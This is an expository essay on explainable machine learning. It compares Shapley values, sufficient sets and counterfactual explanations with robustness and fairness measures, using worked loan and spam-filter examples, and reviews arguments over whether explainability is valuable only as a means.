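Critics can restore the contrast by applying it only after someone has chosen a measure. Measuring robustness requires choosing a distance, a radius and a set of allowed changes, while measuring fairness requires choosing the groups, the outcome and the rate to compare. The model, the data and these choices then determine the result, whether or not anyone understands the model. The false-positive rates of 20% and 5% come from counting applicants, so they would be the same even if nobody at the bank understood the model. Explainability, however, depends on what the audience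 understands, so replacing a loan officer with an engineer could change the result even if the model and the data stayed the same.

A settled value can still be hard to find. Checking local robustness exactly is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, so no known method is fast in every case. Brau and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation and limits how quickly a network's scores can change. The gap between the network's two highest scores then gives a distance within which the answer cannot change. This guaranteed distance may be much shorter than the true distance to the nearest input with a different answer, which is the input a counterfactual explanation would describe. A bank would also have trouble filling in the table above, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

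Robustness is harder to calculate and to specify for language models. Their attention layers combine information from different parts of a text, and standard attention layers have no fixed limit on how quickly their output can change as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with guarantees comparable to those for older image networks. It is also unclear which changes to a text should count as small, since adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a robustness claim about a general-purpose system is incomplete until someone specifies the distribution of tasks and the allowed changes. Fairness measures require a similar decision. For example, a false-positive rate can't be calculated for a chatbot's answers to open questions until someone defines the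 task and which answers count as errors.

Choosing the measure therefore still requires human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues had to ask people whether an altered digit was still the same digit. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism in terms of future arrest, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, an error rate can be arithmetically correct and still misleading. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". But none of these judgements requires anyone to understand how the model works, so the revised contrast with explainability still holds.

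Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) show in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that fairness measures, robustness measures and most post-hoc explanations have the same mathematical form. Each takes a complicated function, sometimes with a distribution of data and a particular input, and returns a few numbers. A computer can calculate a feature attribution without human input, just as it can calculate a false-positive rate. But according to Bordt and colleagues, many attributions lack a clear link to a question that people ask. A false-positive rate measures how often reliable applicants are refused. Different attribution methods give very different answers to "Which features were important?", so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

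This partly supports the critics, since it is a reason to think fairness and robustness measures are better understood than most attributions. But it also shows that the critics have been comparing a fairness measure with the whole concept of explainability. Fairness as a moral concept is no more computable than understanding is. A like-for-like comparison would be between fairness measures and measures of explanation, and Bordt and colleagues think some measures of explanation, including counterfactual explanations, do answer a clear question.

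## Mathematical definitions of explanation and their limits

Researchers have proposed several definitions of explanation that are precise enough for a computer to apply. These definitions give different explanations of the same decision, even when the model is the one-line loan rule.

### Three explanations of one approval

One applicant has both a stable income and a guarantor. If half of all applicants have a stable income, half have a guarantor, and the two are statistically independent, the bank approves three quarters of its applicants.

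Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, uses them to divide a prediction among the features. For this applicant, it measures how the expected output changes as the features are revealed one at a time. Before either is revealed, the expected output is 3/4. If income comes first, it raises the expected output to 1, because a stable income guarantees approval, and the guarantor then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the guarantor adds 1/4 and income adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/8.

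With d features, the score of feature i is the sum, over every set S of other features, of

|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [E(f | S and i) − E(f | S)].

Here E(f | S) is the model's expected output for someone who shares the applicant's values on the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores always sum to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output, which here is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

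Another definition looks for features that guarantee the output. A set S of features is sufficient for an input x if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on the features in S.

The set of all features always passes this test, so the useful sets are the minimal ones, which would fail if any feature were removed. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call such a set an abductive explanation and describe it as an answer to a "Why?" question. This applicant has two abductive explanations, her income alone and her guarantor alone.

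For this applicant, the closest counterfactual is still the one in which she loses both her income and her guarantor. Its distance is two if we count the features that differ.

The table compares the three definitions under the bank's rule and under the stricter rule that requires both features.

| For an applicant with both features | Income or guarantor required | Income and guarantor required |
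|---|---|---|
| Shapley scores | 1/8 each | 3/8 each |
| Minimal sufficient sets | Income alone; guarantor alone | Both together |
| Closest counterfactuals | Lose both | Lose income; lose guarantor |

The entries for sufficient sets and counterfactuals swap places between the two rules because of a general theorem. A sufficient set must include at least one feature from every group of features whose change could reverse the decision, since otherwise that reversal would still be possible. A complete list of one kind of set is therefore enough to work out the other.

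The Shapley scores contain different information because they depend on the other applicants. If 90% of applicants had a stable income, the bank would approve 95% of them, and each of this applicant's features would score only 1/40, although neither she nor the rule had changed. A method can also compare her with one particular person instead of the average. If that person has neither feature, each of hers scores a half under both rules, which is why equal halves could not distinguish the rules earlier.

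Each definition describes something different about a decision. Shapley scores measure how much learning each fact raises the expected output, averaged over the orders in which the facts could be learned. A sufficient set contains facts that guarantee the decision whatever the other facts are. A counterfactual describes what would have to be different for the decision to change.

These answers can seem to conflict. For example, an applicant might have a stable income but no guarantor. Her income alone is sufficient, and the missing guarantor appears in no minimal sufficient set and no closest counterfactual, yet it has a Shapley score of −1/8. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues from Occam's razor that there is no reason to mention such a feature in an explanation. A defender of Shapley values could reply that the score is correct, since learning that someone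 has no guarantor lowers the expected output if her income is still unknown. That is true, but the score would mislead an applicant who wants to know what decided her own case.

### Counterfactuals and robustness

Let D be the distance from an input to its closest counterfactual. The model is locally robust within a distance r of that input exactly when D is greater than r. For the applicant with both features, D is 2, which means the rule is robust to any single change in her features.

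The link holds for any model that sorts inputs into classes. An adversarial example is a small change to the input that changes the model's output. Izza and Marques-Silva show that some set of k features can reverse a prediction exactly when there is an adversarial example that changes at most k features. The distance to the closest counterfactual is therefore a robustness measure, so the critics are right that at least one kind of explanation overlaps with another property on the list.

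However, the counterfactual contains more than the distance. Suppose one bank requires a stable income and another requires a guarantor, and the same person applies to both with neither. Her distance from approval is 1 at each bank, so the two rules are equally robust for her. But she needs a different change for each bank, and a robustness score would not show which.

The overlap between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is harder to accept for images. A counterfactual for an image classifier may be a picture that looks identical to the original but that the classifier labels differently, and few people would call that an explanation. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats this as a paradox, since the same optimisation problem produces both. One proposed solution is that people can describe a change in income in words but not a change in thousands of pixel values. *The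 Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews other proposals, including that attackers want changes nobody notices, while people who receive explanations want changes that are few, realistic and possible to carry out. On either account, whether a counterfactual explains anything depends partly on who receives it and why, which the formula leaves out.

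Sufficient sets are also closely related to robustness. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes an abductive explanation as an irreducible reason why a model has no adversarial example within a given distance. The paper's algorithm finds one using a robustness tool. It starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value, then frees one feature at a time and uses the tool to check whether the output can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes that feature again.

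For the applicant with both features, the algorithm might free income first. Having a guarantor is still enough to ensure approval, so income stays free. Freeing the guarantor as well would make a refusal possible, so the algorithm fixes it again and returns "guarantor". If it had started with the guarantor, it would have returned "income". Both answers are correct, and which one the applicant receives depends only on the order of the search.

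The explanation also depends on the distance allowed. If at most one feature may differ from the applicant's, the bank will approve her whatever the change, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. The explanation of her approval is then that no particular feature had to stay the same.

This method needs at most about one robustness question per feature, although each question can be slow to answer for a large neural network. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, earlier logical methods could handle only networks with a few tens of units. *FAME* (2026) also computes sufficient sets for neural networks, again with guarantees that hold only within a chosen distance.

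Here engineers use robustness checks to produce explanations, whereas critics often describe explanation as a means of checking robustness. Izza and Marques-Silva even argue that existing definitions of robustness have serious flaws, and that robustness tools are important mainly as a building block for explanations. Whether or not they are right about robustness, a technical dependence between two properties doesn't settle which of them people want for the sake of the other.

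### Interpretability as ease of computation

Shapley scores, sufficient sets and counterfactuals explain particular outputs. A definition of interpretability should also let us compare how easy different models are to explain. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them. Under this definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question about the first belongs to an easier complexity class. Complexity classes group problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows as the problem gets larger.

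They study three questions about models with yes-or-no features. What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse the output? What is the smallest sufficient set? If some features are fixed, how many of the possible completions does the model accept? For example, if an applicant has no stable income and nothing else is known, the loan rule accepts one of the two completions, the one with a guarantor.

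The results partly agree with what people already believed. All three questions are easier to answer for decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees, than for neural networks. For linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, two of the questions are easier to answer than for neural networks, and counting is equally hard.

Whether decision diagrams or linear models are more interpretable depends on the question being asked. Finding the smallest number of changes is easy for both. Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy for linear models but NP-complete for decision diagrams, while counting completions is easy for decision diagrams and very hard for linear models. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and present their results as a comparison between a formal notion and common opinion.

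Later work shows a stronger dependence on the question. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that the questions become intractable when just two linear models are combined, while combining a small number of decision trees causes less difficulty. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that a computer can efficiently find certain explanations of a model's overall behaviour, even for neural networks, although the corresponding questions about single predictions lack the mathematical structure that makes this possible.

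This approach defines interpretability without mentioning accuracy, robustness or fairness, as the first sense of "independent" requires. But it has two serious drawbacks. First, complexity classes describe how difficulty grows across a whole class of models, so they can't rank two particular models, such as the written loan rule and a network that has learned it. Second, what is easy for a computer may be hard for a person. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient set for a linear model with ten thousand features, but no loan officer could take in the model, or perhaps even the set.

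The first of the three questions, whether k changes can reverse an output, is equivalent to whether the model fails to be robust within a distance of k. Some of what Barceló and colleagues measure as interpretability is therefore the difficulty of checking robustness. This differs from robustness itself, because a model can be robust and hard to check.

### When a number answers a question

A good definition of explanation needs more than the mathematical form it shares with fairness and robustness measures, because a list of meaningless numbers could have that form too. Bordt and colleagues call anything of this form a "statistic of a function" and ask whether it has an "interpretation", by which they mean that it formalises an intuitive concept and that the relationship between the two is clear.

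Nobody can strictly prove that a mathematical definition captures an intuitive concept, since the concept is informal. Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. The first is convergence, where different definitions turn out to be equivalent. In the 1930s, mathematicians defined computability in several very different ways, using Turing's imaginary machines, Church's system for manipulating expressions and a class of functions built up by fixed rules. All the definitions picked out the same functions, which suggests that they had captured a real concept. The second is derivation, which means listing the properties that any acceptable definition should have and proving that only one definition has them all.

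Counterfactual explanations do well by this standard because they formalise the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Bordt and colleagues also approve of anchors, rules under which the prediction stays steady in a specified region around an input. Feature attributions do badly because their definitions of importance diverge, unlike the definitions of computability.

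Supporters of Shapley values can instead offer a derivation, since Shapley's formula is the only way to divide a team's winnings that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. But the conditions can be applied only once we know how much each smaller team would have won. For a model, someone must first decide what the output "would be" when only some of the features are known. The halves and eighths for the loan applicant come from two such decisions, and the conditions give no reason to prefer either.

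The convergence argument is weaker than it might seem, because fairness measures diverge as well, and Bordt and colleagues still say that those measures usually have an interpretation. But people who report a false-positive rate normally say which error they are counting, whereas the word "importance" is used for the answers to several different questions. The Shapley score of 1/8 has an exact meaning, but few applicants would ask the question it answers, and many would mistake it for the answer to another one.

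Bordt and colleagues conclude that a model's fairness should be measured directly. They consider additive models, which sum one curve for each feature. The curves show how a prediction would respond to a change in the input but, as with the loan rule, they don't show whether the model would discriminate against a historically disadvantaged group once in use. Post-hoc methods are no better, since a model may be unfair even if they give a protected feature such as race an attribution of zero.

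This counts against one version of the claim that explainability is only a means. If the goal were to find out whether a model is fair, explanation would be a worse way to do so, and the bank could do without it. But Bordt and colleagues concede that explanations may help developers find out *why* a classifier is unfair, which they cannot learn from a false-positive rate.

They also think that no single statistic is likely to formalise a concept as broad as "trust" or "understanding". If they are right, a formula for explainability as a whole is unlikely too. They acknowledge the opposing view that a model's explanations should resemble those people give of their own behaviour and could serve similarly broad goals, but they reply that the resemblance is superficial.

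### Features that help without being informative

"Importance" can mislead even when the model is perfect and anyone can read its formula. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a very simple example. Let Y be the outcome that the model should predict, and let X2 be a feature that is statistically independent of Y, so that knowing X2 tells us nothing about Y. The other feature is

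X1 = Y − X2.

Adding X2 to both sides gives Y = X1 + X2. A model that adds the two features therefore predicts Y perfectly and weights them equally, although X2 is unrelated to Y.

For example, suppose that Y and X2 are each 1 or −1, like two independent coin flips, so there are four equally likely cases.

| Y | X2 | X1 = Y − X2 | Model: X1 + X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
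| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Someone who sees only X2 has to guess Y. Someone who sees only X1 knows Y when X1 is 2 or −2 but has to guess when it is 0, so she is right 75% of the time. With both features she is always right, but X2 helps only by removing a disturbance from X1.

Statisticians call a feature like X2 a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use a patient's age to work out whether her blood pressure is unusual for her age. A doctor who learned that age was "important" to the prediction might wrongly conclude that the disease was more common at some ages.

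Haufe and colleagues propose a condition that would prevent this mistake. A method has the *statistical association property* if it gives a feature non-zero importance only when that feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods lack this property, including SHAP, counterfactual explanations, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input), permutation importance (which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy), and integrated gradients (which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature on the way from a baseline input to the actual one).

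When X1 is 2 and X2 is −1, the model's output is 1. The nearest counterfactual with an output of 0, measured by straight-line distance, lowers both features by 0.5. But changing X2 in the world would not affect Y. Haufe and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use such recommendations to try to change the outcome itself. A bank's advice could likewise raise an applicant's score without making her any more likely to repay.

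In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores that each method gives in a noisier version of the example. They constructed cases in which the suppressor had more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not solve the problem. A few methods gave the suppressor a score of zero. One of these, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the example above, the output equals Y, and X2 is independent of Y, so the covariance is zero. The successful methods all use information about how the features are related in the training data.

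The result for Shapley values also depends on how one measures the worth of a set of features. Wilming and colleagues tested several measures. Both common versions of SHAP gave the suppressor a non-zero score, while a version based on the share of variation explained by a single fitted model gave it zero.

These results matter when explanations are used to check for discrimination. A hiring model might use an applicant's sex because it is linked to the outcome in the training data. Or it might use sex to correct for an irrelevant difference in another feature, such as a test on which equally able men and women score differently. The attribution score for sex could be the same in both cases. So neither a high score nor a score of zero for a protected feature establishes whether the model discriminates.

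Defenders of the popular methods can fairly reply that the model does use X2, since its formula includes X2 and accuracy would fall from 100% to 75% without it. Haufe and colleagues recognise that a developer deciding which features she can safely delete should therefore keep X2. They also point out that "using a feature" is ambiguous. When X2 changes in the world, X1 changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the model's output does not change, but it does change if someone edits only the field for X2.

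The statistical association property can also exclude features that matter. Suppose an insurance claim is fraudulent whenever two yes-or-no records disagree, and each record is independently as likely to be yes as no. Neither record alone is associated with fraud, so a method with the property must give both zero importance, even though together they determine whether the claim is fraudulent. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a linear problem and considers features one at a time, and that cases where features interact need clearer definitions. The property is a good requirement for finding individually informative features but a poor general definition of importance.

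The difficulty also applies to simple models. Few models are easier to read than X1 + X2, but a reader cannot tell what role X2 plays without knowing how the two features are related. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even simple models have no single correct interpretation without reference to the data they were trained on.

### An impossibility theorem for attribution

Suppressor variables can mislead people who use a model to learn about the outcome. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing even when the goal is to learn about the model itself.

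The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, as the Shapley scores for the loan applicant did. Linearity means roughly that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of their scores. People often present both conditions as advantages.

A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a bank scores applicants by how many credit cards they have, from one to five, and requires a score of 65. There are equal numbers of applicants at each level. Here are two models the bank might use.

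| Credit cards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Score from model B | 20 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0 |

An applicant with three credit cards scores 60 under either model, and the bank refuses her. The average score is 40 under both. A complete method that uses this average as its baseline must attribute 60 − 40 = 20 to her number of cards in each case. But under model A she should get another card, and under model B she should cancel one. Anyone who sees only the attribution has to give her the same advice in both cases and will be wrong in one of them, which is no better than choosing the advice at random.

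Linearity extends the argument to models that add up contributions from many features, because it allows each contribution to be treated separately. The argument also needs a class of models varied enough to contain both A and B, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. If the bank could use only straight lines, the attribution would be informative, because a positive score for an applicant with more cards than average would mean that extra cards help. The baseline also has to cover inputs beyond those the question is about. Otherwise there might be no room to alter the model nearby and compensate elsewhere.

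The theorem covers several tasks that people use attributions for, including advising applicants and spotting features that a model should not rely on. It shows that attributions can fail this badly, but not how often they do. The models that companies train may behave more regularly than A and B, in which case attributions could be a useful rough guide. But a user would need other evidence of that regularity, because the attribution does not provide it.

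Simple methods can answer some questions because somebody has first decided what the applicant wants to know. If she wants to know how a tiny change in a feature would affect her score, the gradient, the slope of the model at her position, is enough. The slope is upward for model A and downward for model B. For larger changes, the paper recommends evaluating the model repeatedly. For example, the bank could run the model on the same applicant with two cards and with four, and see which change gets her approved.

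### Definitions for stated questions

These results rule out a single attribution score that reliably answers every question about a model. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) also proves that four conditions cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance in it, an explanation that people can interpret, and faithfulness of that explanation to everything the system does. The proof counts an explanation as interpretable if it is short. Roughly speaking, a system that does well in a complex environment must behave in complex ways, and a short description cannot capture all of them.

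This does not affect the loan officer's explanation of one approval, because that explanation is not meant to describe everything the model does. "Your stable income was enough" is short, easy to understand and true. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify which parts of a model's behaviour an explanation covers and why that is enough for its intended use.

A designer who has chosen a type of explanation must still decide which conditions it should meet. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists conditions one might want counterfactuals to meet and proves that several combinations of them are incompatible. It also proves that each combination its results do not rule out is satisfied by at least one method. The designer therefore has a range of consistent definitions to choose from, and her choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

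*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how the requirements for an explanation vary with its purpose. A loan applicant who acts on a list of suggested changes needs the list to be short and every change on it to work. A scientist looking for patterns in how proteins interact may tolerate false leads more easily than missed discoveries, because she can weed out the false leads, and she may be willing to read a much longer explanation.

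Subhash and colleagues reviewed the formulas that researchers use to assess explanations and sorted almost all of them into four categories. One measures faithfulness and another measures how much mental effort an explanation takes. The other two measure robustness and fairness, which are also on the list of trustworthy properties. Explanations are robust if similar inputs receive similar explanations, and unfair if they are more accurate for some groups of people than for others. The robustness and fairness of an explanation can therefore be judged separately from those of the model.

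Haufe and colleagues want developers to find out what information people need, then state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method to solve it. They cite earlier work that did this for advice to applicants. It defined the goal as the smallest set of actions that would change a model's output, given how each action affects the other features. Stating the problem precisely also showed that a perfect solution generally requires complete knowledge of those causal effects, which developers rarely have.

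A formally defined problem can still be the wrong one to solve. Haufe and colleagues admit that no proof can show that a formal definition matches what people wanted to know, and they suggest that specialists from different fields try to agree on the definition. A bank can prove that a counterfactual is the closest one under its distance measure, but only the loan applicant can say whether finding a guarantor would be a smaller change for her than finding a job. Fairness researchers face the same difficulty when they choose which error rate to equalise.

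## The case that explainability is only a means

The right definition of an explanation seems to depend on what the explanation is for. One might conclude that explainability has no value apart from such purposes, and that it doesn't belong on the list beside accuracy, robustness and fairness. No single writer makes the whole case for this conclusion, but several of them supply its premises:

1. People want explanations of AI systems in order to achieve something else, such as checking that a system is fair.
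2. "Explainability" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a system has it, or whether having it would help.
3. People can achieve their further aims without explanations.
4. Understanding a system is not enough to achieve those aims.

If people want explanations only for the sake of something else, explainability is a means. If the word is also vague, and explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for that other goal, a regulator might do better to stop requiring explainability and directly require fair and reliable decisions.

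### Whether people want explanations for the sake of something else

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, as with a system that chooses advertisements. They argue that an explanation is also unnecessary if people have studied and tested the system so thoroughly that they trust it anyway, as with systems that prevent aircraft collisions.

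Explanation becomes useful when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning the system's instructions and tests leave out something people care about. This differs from ordinary uncertainty because nobody can calculate the effect of a requirement that was never written down, whereas an officer tracking a missile can calculate how unsure she should be about its position.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this kind. Engineers cannot list every way a self-driving car might fail. A bank may want to avoid discrimination but be unable to define every form of it. A clinical system may choose treatments that lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking them. Two clear goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways nobody fully understands. A scientist may want knowledge, a goal nobody knows how to specify completely.

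In each situation, an explanation can help people notice what the specification missed. For example, if the explanation of a medical prediction mentions a factor that cannot cause the disease, a doctor has reason not to base treatment on it.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, applies a similar approach to medicine. Doctors already use drugs that nobody fully understands and scanners that few of them could explain, so a model's opacity matters only if it interferes with some purpose. Grote identifies two main purposes that it threatens. One is ensuring that a model works outside the conditions of its training. Many models that seemed to diagnose Covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders, so they could easily fail at another hospital. The other is helping doctors make good decisions with a model.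 A doctor who doesn't know what a prediction is based on cannot easily tell when to overrule it, and junior doctors may defer to the model instead of developing their own judgement.

These accounts support the premise that people usually want explanations for some further purpose, but that purpose isn't always another property on the list of trustworthy properties. A model's ability to work at a new hospital is a form of robustness, but knowing when to overrule the model is not, and neither is a scientist's knowledge. Grote also says the two medical purposes are not the only ones.

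Something valuable as a means can still be well defined and necessary. Doctors measure blood pressure mainly to prevent heart attacks and strokes, but blood pressure has an exact definition, and doctors would prevent fewer strokes if they stopped measuring it.

The argument from incompleteness implies that people should need explanations less as they specify their aims more fully, which is awkward for defenders of explainability. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that research on fairness and privacy flourished once researchers had formal criteria, "without the need for interpretability". How much explanation people will still need therefore depends largely on how complete such criteria can become.

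### Whether the word is too vague

Defining an interpretable AI system as one that people can understand doesn't specify what they should understand. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan points out that it could be the prediction, the process that produced it or the reasons that justify it. If someone asks a friend why she gave an answer, a description of her neurons firing may correctly state the cause, but it doesn't give a reason. Similarly, tracing the activity inside a neural network may not help someone who wants to know whether its answer is justified. Krishnan nevertheless says that the paper doesn't make a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

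Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that many researchers propose methods without a purpose. In a typical paper of this kind, the researchers begin by saying that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust or debugging. They then present a formal method, some attractive pictures and a benchmark they invented, but don't show that the pictures help anyone trust or debug a model. Freiesleben and König argue that until explainability has an accepted definition, only a purpose can connect such a method with the real world.

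Different purposes can also require different explanations of the same decision. Suppose a bank would have approved an applicant if she had been younger. If she wants advice for her next application, the explanation should leave out her age, since she can't change it. If she wants to contest the decision, her age may be the most important thing to mention.

Freiesleben and König think that explanation needs a definition even if it has a purpose. People could propose an unlimited number of "explanations", so researchers need to work out what would count as an explanation of the thing in question before they test which ones help a particular person.

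Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, criticise the assumption that if a method makes a model explainable, in some vague sense, its users can then justify its decisions to the people affected, who will come to trust it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) follows similar reasoning when it states that trustworthiness first requires explainability. But people may reject a justification even if they understand the model, and they may trust a model they don't understand because of its past performance or the reputation of whoever recommends it. Lipton's account of trust as confidence in performance also raises doubt about whether trust depends on explainability.

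To find out what explanation methods can do, Renftle and colleagues imagine Alice, whose spam filter has just flagged an email, and consider seven questions she might ask.

| Alice's question | What an answer requires, according to Renftle and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Why did the filter classify this email as spam? | An account of the data and choices that produced the filter |
| How does the filter distinguish spam from other email? | A simple description of the filter in terms she understands |
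| What distinguishes spam from other email in the training data? | A varied set of simple rules that fit the data |
| How does the filter work? | A description of the whole training procedure |
| Does it work like her old filter? | A comparison of the two models |
| Why does it disagree with her about this email? | A comparison with her own reasoning, which she may be unable to state |
| What distinguishes spam from normal email in general? | An agreed definition of spam |

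They conclude that current methods address only the question of how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. A good answer would be a simple function that behaves much like the filter and refers to things Alice understands, such as the sender or the word "money". Such a function may not exist, because any simple function may describe the filter badly and the filter may rely on numerical patterns that people have no words for.

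This conclusion seems too strict about why the filter flagged Alice's email. She may only want to know what in the email made the difference, not how developers trained the filter, and "it would have reached you without the word 'money'" would answer that. The loan applicant can likewise learn why the bank approved her without learning who wrote the rule. Renftle and colleagues themselves mention that a counterfactual could answer one version of the question. Their results replace a vague demand with questions clear enough for researchers to work on, so they don't make explainability meaningless.

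Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a way to evaluate explanations without first agreeing on a formal definition. They distinguish three levels:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real people and real tasks. For example, researchers might test whether doctors make better diagnoses with an explanation, and compare it with explanations that other people have written.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses people and simplified tasks. Participants might predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output.
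- **Functionally grounded evaluation** uses no people. A computer calculates a substitute for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it mentions. This works best after experiments with people have shown that the substitute is a good one.

The experiment with doctors tests whether explanations serve a purpose. Asking people to predict a model's output tests whether they understand the model, and their score doesn't depend on whether the model is accurate or fair. So although Doshi-Velez and Kim present interpretability as a way to check other properties, they also describe how to measure it separately. But success at a simplified task may not carry over to a real one, and they list how the levels of evaluation relate as an open problem.

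### Whether people can do without explanations

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that people who speak of a "black box problem" mistake one possible solution, interpretability, for the problem itself. A bank worried about discrimination should look for the best way to prevent it, which may not involve interpreting its model. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews this argument and three others against requiring explanations.

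Robbins argues that useful explanations would make machine learning unnecessary. An explanation helps only someone who can tell good reasons for a decision from bad ones, and Robbins claims that such a person could write the good reasons into an ordinary program. Buijsman replies that people often recognise good decisions without being able to write down rules for making them. Most people can identify a cat or a good driver but would struggle to define either. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, are sympathetic to Robbins but also reject this argument. They point out that a law school might know that only grades and a test score should count, and still need a model to find the best way to combine them.

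London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and thinks people should likewise judge AI systems by whether they work. Buijsman replies that doctors could still explain why they prescribed aspirin, by pointing to their experience of its benefits. This reply isn't decisive, because a doctor could also point to a model's record. Grote objects on more practical grounds that evidence of a model's performance doesn't transfer to new settings the way evidence from drug trials does.

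Durán and Jongsma base their argument on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They argue that doctors can therefore be justified in believing a reliable model's outputs without an explanation. They add that explanation methods only shift the need for justification to the explanation, which somebody must then show is correct. Buijsman denies that this leads to an endless series of explanations. For instance, a bank can check a proposed counterfactual by running the model on the altered application. Other methods are harder to check because their explanations provide no way to test the assumptions they rely on, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes.

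Krishnan's argument covers more aims than the others. Krishnan argues that a model's reliability can justify believing its outputs, and that fairness measures and the study of training data can be used to find discrimination. Buijsman largely accepts the point about discrimination, and Bordt and colleagues also recommend measuring fairness directly. But Buijsman thinks the measures may not catch every problem, and that explanations could help with the rest.

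Reliability is a less satisfactory substitute, since a model with an excellent record can still be wrong about a particular person. As Buijsman explains, software can flag unusual cases, in which mistakes are more likely, but it can't identify which of them the model has handled sensibly. A similar difficulty arises when a loan officer and a model use the same facts and disagree. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features each considered. But knowing that both considered the applicant's income doesn't settle which drew the better conclusion from it, and an officer who disagreed with a colleague would ask for the colleague's reasons.

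Krishnan also recommends testing models to see which features they track, without following their calculations step by step. Many researchers would call the results post-hoc explanations. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "explanation", which in a broader sense covers some of the proposed substitutes.

Incomplete specifications are a more serious obstacle to replacing explanation. A bank can compare false-positive rates only for groups it has thought of. Suppose its model penalises gaps in employment. The rates might be equal for men and women and for every ethnic group, while people who have recovered from a long illness do badly. An employee who learns that the model penalises gaps may think of these people, and the bank can then check how the model treats them by measuring it. The explanation is useful here because it gives the employee the idea of what to measure. Similarly,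 somebody must suspect that a model relies on the position of patients' shoulders before a hospital can test for it.

If nobody can list everything that matters, no list of measurements can take over this role. But complaints from customers or trials at new hospitals may also reveal what a list leaves out, and an explanation may fail to mention the one feature that matters. Grote accordingly says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new conditions. Developers could instead train the model on more varied data or remove misleading details from the images. But Grote doubts that either would be enough alone in medicine, where privacy rules limit the data and images contain too many misleading details to remove.

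Babic and colleagues would replace explanation with justification. An explanation gives the reasons that produced a decision, whereas a justification gives good reasons in its favour. They compare this with an American appeals court, which examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what motivated the judge. On their view, a patient near the bottom of a kidney waiting list needs to hear why the order of the list is morally acceptable. Justifying the order means weighing factors such as medical need and the chance of a successful transplant, which an automatic post-hoc explanation doesn't do.

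However, a justification may depend on an explanation. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and finds that Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to go without treatment. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if doctors are failing to detect sickness in Black patients. Nobody can settle the moral question without finding out why the gap arose. The comparison with courts has a similar limit, since Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal.

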